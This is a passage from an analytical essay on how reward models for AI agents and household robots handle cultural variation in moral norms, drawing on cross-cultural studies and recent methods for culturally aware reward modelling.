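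The experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could train a robot in a simulated home on one judge model's rewards, without mentioning any country, and record it at a series of dinners. People in countries such as Romania, Argentina, Jordan and South Korea would rate the same recordings without knowing how the robot was trained. They would also rate a second robot trained only to finish the task, because low ratings from one country might otherwise only mean that people there dislike robots or give lower marks in general. A third robot, run directly by the judge model with no training, would show whether training had widened the differences in ratings between countries.

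## How much moral judgement is shared, and when local norms should decide

A judge model that learned mostly from Western text can still make sound moral judgements for people elsewhere. If every society condemns theft, it hardly matters that the model learned this from Americans. Where societies disagree, the model's answer may even be better than the local one for the people whom a local norm harms. A narrow human prior therefore makes only some of a reward's judgements worse.

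### Seven rules in sixty societies

The broadest evidence for shared morals comes from anthropology. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They used game theory to derive seven kinds of behaviour that they predicted people everywhere would consider good: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting property.

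They looked for the seven behaviours in anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies, sampled at random from six regions of the world. Two of the researchers read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms and marked whether each presented any of the behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 relevant paragraphs. This produced 962 observations, and in 961 the behaviour was considered good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who reportedly admired open theft as a sign of dominance, though seven other paragraphs describe them as approving of respect for property.

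Respect for property appeared in 90 per cent of the societies and helping family in 78 per cent, but fair division in only 15 per cent. Curry and colleagues attribute much of this variation to missing information, since they found more of the rules in societies that had more written about them. *Gods are watching and so what?* similarly says that coded ethnographic records in general suffer from systematic gaps and outdated coding.

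The coding also made approval easy to find. Merely mentioning "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. The property rule covered theft from one's own group "at least", so praise for raiding neighbouring groups would not have counted as evidence against the rule. Still, the coders never disagreed about whether a paragraph showed approval or condemnation, and a society that despised courage or honoured people for neglecting their parents would probably have stood out.

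In a comment on the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom objects that people also moralise things that have little to do with cooperation, such as sex and the treatment of the dead. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* similarly criticises the theory for neglecting disgust and purity. Curry and colleagues reply that many of these rules may turn out to serve cooperation. Either way, a household robot handles food, laundry and sometimes bodies, so it will encounter purity rules that the seven may not cover.

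The seven rules are also broad. The researchers noticed that who could own what varied considerably, including whether people could own each other, so people can agree that property deserves respect and still disagree about slavery. "Fairness" covers both equal shares and shares in proportion to effort. Two other commentators, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. That player thought a proportional split was fairer, while the other preferred an equal one.

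### Shared goods, different rankings

Two societies can value the same things and still make opposite choices. Curry and colleagues could not measure how strongly each society held its values, but they had the impression that some put family before the group and others put the group first. The philosopher David Wong, also commenting on the study, gives an example from within Confucianism. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, but the later Confucian Xunzi told sons to follow righteousness rather than their fathers.

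A reward has to settle such conflicts because it combines all the values into one number. Suppose two countries both want a car to save more lives and to save the young. In the first, each life is worth 2 points and youth adds 3. In the second, each life is worth 3 points and youth adds 2. If the car can save either one child or two elderly people, the first country prefers to save the child (5 points against 4) and the second prefers to save the elderly pair (6 against 5). A reward model that had learned both values but used the first country's weights would wrongly favor the child in the second country.

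Real differences of this kind appeared in the Moral Machine, an online game in which players chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Averaged over the other features of the scenarios, players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones.

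The researchers then grouped 130 countries by the strength of nine such preferences and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern one, which includes Latin America. Players in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for people over pets. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the more its players' choices tended to differ from Americans' (a correlation of 0.49).

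Language models don't reproduce these national differences well. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) cites a test of 19 models in 107 languages, in which most models' answers matched each country's preferences only weakly.

A second study used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, gave 70,000 people three versions. On average across countries, 81 per cent would divert the trolley onto a track where it kills one worker, 72 per cent would divert it if that worker's body were needed to stop it, and 51 per cent would push a man off a footbridge to stop it. In all 42 countries, people accepted the first sacrifice most often and the third least often, but the share who accepted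 each one varied by country.

A judge model that must answer "yes" or "no" needs more than a shared order. Average support for pushing the man was 51 per cent and varied widely between countries, so a judge that followed each country's majority would probably approve in some and disapprove in others. The players in both studies chose to take part, and about a third of those in the second were young, college-educated men. If such people resemble one another across borders, whole populations may differ more than these results suggest.

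People seem to agree more about ordinary wrongdoing than about trolley problems, where every option kills someone. Curry and colleagues cite an earlier study of India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia that found general consensus on how far to tolerate various antisocial acts, how severely to punish them and how to rank them. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, which reports research in the United States, Britain, Israel and Brazil, suggests that people in different countries also connect the same arguments with the same opinions. If so, engineers might be able to use one list of considerations in many places and change only how much weight each one gets.

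### When local opinion supports harm

In the World Values Survey, 91 per cent of respondents in New Zealand said a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 23 per cent in Tajikistan, where most chose an answer between "never" and "always". GPT-3.5's answer was "never". Fitting a reward to the Tajik answers would make it less Western, but it would also be worse for Tajik wives.

*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) tested whether models less tied to WEIRD values endorse more violations of human rights. The researchers had five models answer the survey's questions and measured how closely the spread of each model's answers matched that of respondents in each country. They ranked the countries by this similarity, then correlated the ranking with five others, which ordered the countries by how Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic they are. A correlation of 1 means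 the rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM then assessed whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two models classified it as one. In the table, the second column gives the average of each model's five correlations, and the others give the percentage of answers counted as violating each document.

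| Model | Closeness to WEIRD countries | Universal Declaration | ASEAN declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3 | 0.24 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.18 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.17 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Less WEIRD models such as BLOOM and Qwen were 2 to 4 percentage points more likely than GPT-4 to violate human rights. The abstract gives this difference as per cent and doesn't limit the comparison to GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was as close to WEIRD countries as GPT-4, but its violation rate under the Universal Declaration was almost the same as Qwen's. Under the ASEAN declaration, written by South-East Asian governments, GPT-3.5 did worst of all. The clearest pattern is that GPT-4 did best under every document, which might reflect its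 general ability or its safety training.

The judges' errors could also account for gaps this small. The researchers checked 150 answers by hand and found the judges right 91 per cent of the time. But if about 14 per cent of answers are violations, a judge that never reported one would be right 86 per cent of the time. The judges also counted some purely descriptive answers as violations. One was GPT-4 and BLOOM's answer that opposition candidates are prevented from running "fairly often", although the question asks what happens in elections, not what should happen.

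Other answers did endorse discrimination. BLOOM and Llama 3 agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man, and BLOOM and GPT-3.5 agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. People in less WEIRD countries were more likely to give such answers. The study is therefore a reason not to copy local majorities on every question, but it doesn't show that making a model less Western generally makes it worse.

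### Whose human rights

One objection to using human rights as the standard is that they are Western too. In 1947, while the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration, the board of the American Anthropological Association warned that what one society considers a human right "may be regarded as anti-social by another people".

*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* answers that African, Asian and Latin American states supported the declaration in 1948, and that governments in Africa, Asia and the Arab world later wrote charters with the same core principles. The later charters are better evidence than the 1948 support, because independent governments adopted them, whereas much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule in 1948 and had no vote. The charters give more weight to collective rights in Africa and to state sovereignty in the ASEAN and Arab documents, but all of them affirm dignity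 and equality.

Neither a government nor a survey majority speaks for everyone in a country. The 23 per cent of Tajik respondents who said that wife-beating is never justified are as Tajik as the rest, and anyone who defends the practice as local custom has to explain why this minority's view counts for less. A standard with a narrow origin can still protect people who had no part in writing it.

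### Four standards and one refusal

Suppose a robot helps an 84-year-old woman at home. Her doctor has prescribed a heart tablet, and her daughter has told the robot to make sure she takes it. Tonight she refuses. The robot can drop the matter, ask again later, tell the daughter or crush the tablet into her soup. The option that earns the highest reward depends on what the reward is meant to measure.

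A robot could follow majority opinion in the place where it works. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* comes close to this by scoring models against each country's Moral Machine preferences, though it notes that a country's values are "not a single point". Following the majority could help win public acceptance. Awad and colleagues argue that people won't buy or tolerate self-driving cars whose ethical rules they reject. But they don't go as far as letting the majority decide, and according to MIT News, Awad thinks such preferences should inform public discussion.

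If 60 per cent of local people think that a daughter should decide for her mother, this reward favours obeying the daughter. Strong training could then make the robot obey the daughter in nearly every home, including the homes of women who disagree. Frail old people will usually be a minority of those surveyed, and in the Moral Machine experiment most respondents were willing to sacrifice the old for the young.

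A reward could instead track the wishes of the person affected, the standard Ghate and colleagues used in their steerability tests. Under this standard, the robot would accept the woman's refusal. Wong gives a reason to adopt it when he asks whether the seven cooperative rules leave room for autonomy, the freedom to pursue one's own idea of a worthwhile life.

That seems right if she understands the risk. It is less clear if she is confused about what the tablet is for, or if she asked the robot last month to insist she take it on her bad days. Her daughter, who may have to nurse her if she has a stroke, is affected too. A woman who has spent her life deferring to her family may also say what they want to hear, so her stated wish may not be entirely her own.

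A third possibility is a shared minimum, with local norms deciding everything above it. Wong's own view is close to this, since he favours pluralism over both extreme relativism and strict universalism. Medical ethics has a similar idea, the "common morality", which *How "moral" are the principles of biomedical ethics?* describes as values so widely shared that they "form a stable social compact". *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* also comes close to this view, proposing that developers build human-rights principles into training and combine them with public feedback.

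Under such a standard, the robot would never force or trick the woman into taking the tablet, and it would call for help in an emergency. Local custom could settle how often to ask and in what words. But engineers can't derive the minimum directly from the ethnographic evidence. Curry and colleagues' list of good behaviour includes both caring for a frail relative and showing respect to older people, which conflict in this case. Human-rights principles give a firmer reason not to deceive her, though they don't settle whether telling her daughter is a kindness or a breach of privacy.

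The last option is a single standard that the developer publishes and applies everywhere. Germany did something similar at the national level in 2017, when an ethics commission issued rules for automated driving. One rule forbids cars to distinguish between people by age or other personal features, which conflicts with the strong public preference for saving children. Awad and colleagues warn that any government that adopts such a rule will have to explain it and face a backlash when a car kills a child, though they don't say the commission was wrong.

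The care robot's published rule might be to offer the tablet twice, explain the risk, record the refusal, tell a nurse and never hide medicine in food. The family would know the rule before the robot arrived, and a regulator could check it. The rule would still seem cold in some homes and intrusive in others. Publishing it also does little for someone in a care home who had no say in choosing the robot.

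### Manners and harm

These standards conflict less if the reward treats manners and harm separately. Suppose the woman is refusing soup this time. In some families, a polite person declines the first offer and accepts the second, so a robot that takes the first "no" literally may leave her hungry. The robot needs local knowledge to understand what she wants. But once it is clear that she means no, local custom is a poor reason to deceive her.

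The household's own norms should usually decide questions of manners, because mistakes are mostly small and the people affected can correct the robot the next day. For serious harm, the case for the shared minimum is stronger, because the person harmed may be someone the local majority ignores. Publishing that minimum would let outsiders challenge it.

Adding manners and harm together in one score would undo the separation between them. If a reward gave 1 point for each courteous remark and took off 2 for hiding a medicine tablet, a robot that made three courteous remarks while hiding the tablet would still gain a point. The Jiminy Cricket score has the same weakness. An absolute ban on hiding medicine would avoid the problem, because no number of courteous remarks could outweigh it.

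Some cases will be hard to classify as either manners or harm. Wong points out that Confucian rituals for greeting people and sharing meals express respect as well as good form, so serving a grandmother last could humiliate her. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* reports that the researchers couldn't always agree on whether an answer violated someone's rights, for example whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours is a violation or a personal preference. The judge models got about 85 per cent of these disputed cases wrong, so developers shouldn't leave it to a judge model to separate manners from harm.

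## Ways to fit a reward to the people it serves

A reward can reflect a household's norms only if it draws on information about them. Engineers can train the judge model to write down local criteria before it scores, infer a reward from what local people do, keep separate scores for groups that disagree, or state the rule in the instructions. With each method, someone must still decide which people count as local.

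### A judge that writes local criteria first

Zhang and colleagues developed the training method Think-as-Locals after finding that weaker reward models reacted more to surface features than to customs. The judge model reads a question and two answers, writes out the cultural criteria a good answer should meet, and then picks an answer. For the table robot, it might write that nobody in this community eats before the eldest person does, and then prefer the robot that waited for the grandmother.

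The judge learns to do this through reinforcement learning, with a reward in two parts. One part is +1 if its pick matches the label in the training data and −1 if not. The other measures how much the written criteria helped. In simplified form, with q for the question and its two answers, z for the criteria and j for the correct verdict,

$$R_{\text{criteria}} = \log P(j \mid q, z) - \log P(j \mid q)$$

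If the judge gives the correct verdict a probability of 50 per cent without any criteria and 80 per cent after writing some, the reward for those criteria is ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If the criteria lowered the probability to 30 per cent, the reward would be −0.51. The judge makes several attempts at each comparison, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average.

Zhang and colleagues trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 this way and tested them in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. M-RewardBench, the second test here, measures general ability.

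| Size of judge | CARB before | CARB after | M-RewardBench before | M-RewardBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 62.6 | 78.8 | 77.1 | 80.4 |
| 14 billion | 63.6 | 82.1 | 80.4 | 84.0 |
| 32 billion | 71.4 | 84.3 | 86.0 | 89.5 |

The smallest trained judge scored higher on CARB than an untrained Qwen model more than 30 times its size, which scored 76.0.

Much of this gain may come from the training data, though. The researchers also used their data to retrain RM-R1, a rival judge that reasons before it decides but doesn't use their structured criteria. Its score rose from 54.6 to 75.5. The untrained Qwen model scored 62.6, so the data without the new method would account for about 13 of the 16 points that Think-as-Locals gained. Another test suggests something similar. Accuracy dropped most when the researchers removed the reward for correct picks, while removing the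 reward for criteria mainly made response length more erratic. Still, the criteria do seem to direct the judge's attention better, since after training its scores depended more on the custom and less on surface features.

The method can fail because it rewards criteria for making the labelled verdict more probable, whether or not local people would recognise them. A judge could be rewarded for inventing a custom that happens to lead to the right label. However, the criteria are in writing, so a family can read them and object.

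### Training an agent on cultural scores

Better judging is useful only if it improves the agent. *CRISP* tested this by training three small language models on the scores from one of its reward models. It also used its reward models to pick answers.

CRISP starts with 1,629 norms from 19 cultures, which language models used to write everyday scenes where a norm matters but nobody mentions it. In one scene, a colleague at a German workplace receives a farewell gift, and the custom is to open it straight away. General reward models preferred an answer in which the colleague thanked everyone warmly and saved the gift for later, while CRISP's reward model preferred one in which the colleague opened it in front of the group.

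Training on CRISP's scores improved all three models' results on the researchers' own test by 0.24 to 0.73 points on a five-point scale. On *CultureForest*, a test built by other researchers, one model gained 11.9 points out of 100, another gained 1.4 and the third gained nothing. Training on a general reward model instead lowered the same models' results on that test by 8 to 32 points. The researchers blame badly formatted answers for a small loss in one of their own runs. The same fault could explain some of these larger losses, so they may be weaker evidence against general rewards than they appear.

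GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers on the researchers' own test, and an automatic grader also supplied the scores used to train the reward model. If both graders make the same mistakes about a culture, the test won't reveal them. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol about as closely as with one another (correlations of 0.75 and 0.71), which is some reassurance.

Training also made answers worse in scenes where a model had already identified the norm clearly, so applying a cultural reward everywhere may damage behaviour that was already right. An additional reward for basing the answer on the right norm reduced this decline.

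### Learning a reward from what people do

Engineers can also watch local people instead of relying on a model's account of them. Inverse reinforcement learning takes the behaviour they observe and looks for a reward under which it would make sense, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the behaviour that earns the most. The inferred reward gives a positive or negative value to features of a situation, such as an empty plate or an elder who is still eating.

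Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Culturally-attuned AI* (earlier version: *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, 2023) on 300 people in the United States, 190 of whom described themselves as White and 110 as Latino. Participants played a simplified form of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks make onion soup in adjoining kitchens. One cook has to walk much farther to get onions. The other can pass onions across a small bridge, but then has less time to make soup.

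In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but sharing varied far more within each group than between them. Group membership accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. The difference was no longer statistically significant in the third round. By then, half of the participants had received help from a computer-controlled partner, and they shared significantly more than they had at first.

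The researchers then inferred a separate reward from each group's play. Both rewards assigned a high value to onions in one's own pot. The reward inferred from Latino players assigned more value to the other cook having an onion, and agents that used it were more likely to share. This remained true in six new kitchen layouts without further training.

A harder transfer test replaced onions with money. The agent received a regular salary and at each step either kept its savings or gave one unit to a poorer partner. The agent with the Latino group's reward donated more often. However, the researchers had specified by hand that "other agent has onion" meant the other agent had a resource, and making that connection is a large part of what a robot would have to do on its own. No people played the donation game, so nobody knows whether the two groups would differ as the agents did. Oliveira and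 colleagues themselves cite a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently once the experimenter framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

Rajesh Rao, one of the researchers, told the University of Washington (2025) that he expects the method to scale with more, and more varied, cultural data. A deeper difficulty is that different rewards can explain the same behaviour, as Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For example, a robot might watch a family serve the grandmother first every night. The family may be honouring her age or her position as head of the household, or she may simply sit nearest the kitchen. A reward based on any of these reasons would fit every dinner the robot has seen, but the three rewards could lead it to serve different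 people first when a neighbour older than the grandmother comes to eat.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues try to make the inferred reward more intelligible by splitting it into named values. Their agents share a measure of how well an outcome serves each value, and differ in the weights they give to the values:

$$R_{\text{person}} = w_1 R_1 + w_2 R_2 + \dots + w_n R_n$$

Two people could agree on what counts as respect and what counts as saving food, but rank the two values differently. The researchers tested this in simulations of firefighting and route choice, and found it hard to separate values that tend to rise and fall together. The same problem would arise in a family that respects its elders and hates waste if the grandmother always finished her plate.

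Learning a reward from people's behaviour avoids a language model's assumptions about what they value, but it copies whatever they do. If a family routinely serves its daughters last, the inferred reward will favour serving them last. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could learn prejudice this way and suggest filters on what it learns and does, but such filters need a standard from outside the behaviour.

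### Keeping groups of raters apart

A reward model that predicts a range of scores, like the one Siththaranjan and colleagues trained, can show that raters disagree about waiting. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) divides such models into three types. Some predict an average and a spread, some give a probability to each of several possible scores, and some combine several reward models.

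The type of model affects whether the reward can show that people are split. Suppose waiting is worth 1 point to 70 households and −1 to the other 30. A model that predicts an average and a spread would give an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.92. A reader could conclude from these figures that most households are mildly pleased, although none of them is. A model that gives separate probabilities to 1 and −1 can show both groups.

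Neither result shows what a particular family wants. Many methods for personal rewards require a record of which rater made each choice. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) addresses the case where that record is missing, for policies that control embodied agents such as robots.

If engineers do know the groups, they can train a separate reward for each one and choose the policy whose worst-off group does best. In symbols, with g for a group and r with a subscript g for its reward,

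$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,[\,r_g\,]$$

To apply this to the 70 and 30 households, suppose a household gets one point for each dinner at which the robot follows its custom. Suppose also that everyone finds it acceptable, but not ideal, for the robot to ask before clearing, so a dinner at which it asks is worth 0.7 points.

| What the robot does | 70 households that prefer waiting | 30 that prefer early clearing | Average |
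|---|---|---|---|
| Always waits | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.70 |
| Waits at 70% of dinners | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| Waits at half of dinners | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Always asks | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Follows the household it is in | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

If the robot can only wait or clear early, the rule makes it wait at half of all dinners. The minority gains, but the average falls from 0.7 to 0.5. If the robot can also ask, the rule makes it ask, and the minority gains without lowering the average. A designer who looked only at averages would have no reason to prefer asking to always waiting. The result in the last row is better still, but the robot can achieve it only if it knows which household it is serving.

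The rule doesn't depend on group size, so it would give the same answers if only one household in 100 preferred early clearing. It also requires the groups' scores to share a common scale, which Bradley–Terry scores lack. An engineer could add ten points to all of one group's scores and ensure that this group never counted as the worst off. Choosing a common scale is therefore a decision about whose dissatisfaction matters, even if it looks like a technical adjustment.

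*APPA* (2026) has each group return its own reward for every output, calculated from preference data that stay with the group. A central program then combines the rewards to balance average satisfaction against the satisfaction of the worst-off group. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods meant to respect diversity can still end up with a single target if they merge all acceptable alternatives at the last step.

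Separate models for separate countries avoid that merging. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, trained one for each of seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel, on picks from the PRISM dataset. They began with a general reward model and discarded local picks that it already predicted. They then gave less weight to the picks it contradicted most strongly:

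$$W = \min\left(e^{(r_{+} - r_{-})/\beta},\; 1\right)$$

Here r₊ is the general model's score for the answer the local rater picked, r₋ is its score for the rejected answer, and β sets how sharply the weight falls as r₋ rises above r₊. When β is 1, the local rater's choice has a weight of 0.61 if the general model scores the rejected answer half a point higher, and 0.05 if the gap is three points.

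The general model predicted 58.6 per cent of local picks on average. Ordinary training on each country's picks raised this to 62.1 per cent, and the best version of the new method reached 63.4 per cent, so most of the improvement came simply from using local data. Where a country's raters disagreed with the general model, the best version matched only 29 per cent of their picks. Another setting of the method matched 41 per cent and lost less than a percentage point of overall accuracy.

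Oh and colleagues don't think a higher figure on those picks is necessarily better, because strong disagreement may come from careless rating or lead to a skewed model. But a firmly held local custom would produce the same disagreement. If the general model strongly favoured clearing plates early, the weighting would give almost no weight to raters from a place where that is an insult.

### Writing the rule down, or asking

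A written rule is often enough if someone in the household can state it briefly and the model reads it before acting or scoring. Kim and colleagues' simulated robot obeyed nearly all the household rules that the researchers reversed. Ghate and colleagues found that judges did much better when given only the relevant statements about a user than when given 200.

When nobody has written down the relevant norm, a model can try to do so. In *NORMCRAFT* (2026), one model infers which norm applies to a situation and writes it down, and a second model, with no further training, uses it to respond. On the SafeWorld test, this beat training the second model directly by 18.0 percentage points for coverage and 14.1 for faithfulness. The written norms can still be poor. On the CultureBank test, the smallest trained norm-writer scored 76.9 for coverage but only 25.3 for faithfulness.

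An agent trained on rewards must itself learn to read and follow rules, so putting a rule in the judge's prompt isn't enough. An engineer could give the same written household rule to both the judge and the agent, and change it from one training episode to the next. The agent would then earn rewards for following whichever rule it was given, and a family could write its own after delivery. The agent might still fail to follow kinds of rules that never appeared in training.

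The robot can also ask. Whether it should depends on how long it will stay and how much a mistake matters. Suppose following the wrong custom lowers a family's score by one point per dinner, and asking lowers it by two points because it interrupts the meal. A robot that always waits is wrong in 30 per cent of homes, so it lowers the score by 0.3 points per dinner on average. Asking on the first evening is therefore better on average if the robot stays for at least seven dinners. A caterer's robot that serves each family once would do better to guess, unless the question is about something like a nut allergy.

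The answer may also depend on who gives it. A daughter who set up the robot might say the family likes quick service, while her mother, who eats slowly, would rather it waited.

### Who defines the culture

Researchers often use surveys to build a cultural reward for a whole country. *CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a country's norm as its most common answer to a question in the World Values Survey. The researchers selected 62 questions whose most common answers differ between countries, and turned each country's answer into a statement. One statement for Iraq is that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. A judge model gives the agent's response a reward of 1 if it supports a relevant statement and contradicts none, −1 if it contradicts any, and 0 if it does neither.

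The researchers trained a small Qwen model for each of nine countries. For Iraq, the match with the survey's spread of answers rose from 70.8 to 86.4 out of 100. They asked the models whether people who have cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care home. The Iraqi model answered yes, on the grounds that caring for family is a fundamental responsibility in Iraqi culture, while a model trained on example answers listed considerations on both sides.

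The second reply may be more useful to an Iraqi who has cut off an abusive parent. Zhao and colleagues' reward penalises a response that contradicts the most common answer by the same amount whether 95 or 55 per cent of Iraqis gave that answer. Preference data from a country split 70 to 30 would at least record the minority's answer, whereas here the researchers leave it out when they write the statement, before training begins.

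More detailed descriptions of people are a partial remedy. *ACE-Align* (2026) tests how well models match survey answers when the imagined person is described at four levels of detail. For models trained with one common reward-based method, the average score fell from 83.9 to 82.8 as the description became more specific. The drop is small, but it suggests that models are somewhat less accurate for particular kinds of people in a country than for the country as a whole.

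*CRISP* warns against using its reward models to make assumptions about people from their cultural identity alone. By Oliveira and colleagues' figures, a robot that treated every Latino household as generous and every White one as selfish would be relying on a label that explained about 4 per cent of the differences in one online game.

Some people also belong to several cultures, but CRISP's reward model needs a culture as an input. Suppose a family in Berlin has a German father and a mother from a country where people open gifts later, in private. Neither country's label fits the family, and an average of the two customs would be meaningless because they have to open a gift either at once or later. They may open gifts from his relatives at once and put aside gifts from her relatives. No survey of either country would contain that rule.

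A cultural reward can still be a reasonable first guess if the household can easily overrule it. Suppose 70 per cent of families in a region prefer the robot to wait before clearing the table, and a complaint about waiting is four times as likely from a family that prefers early clearing. After two complaints, the probability that this family prefers waiting falls to about 13 per cent. A robot that updates its guess needs the regional figure only for the first few dinners, while one whose reward fixed the custom during training would keep waiting despite the complaints.
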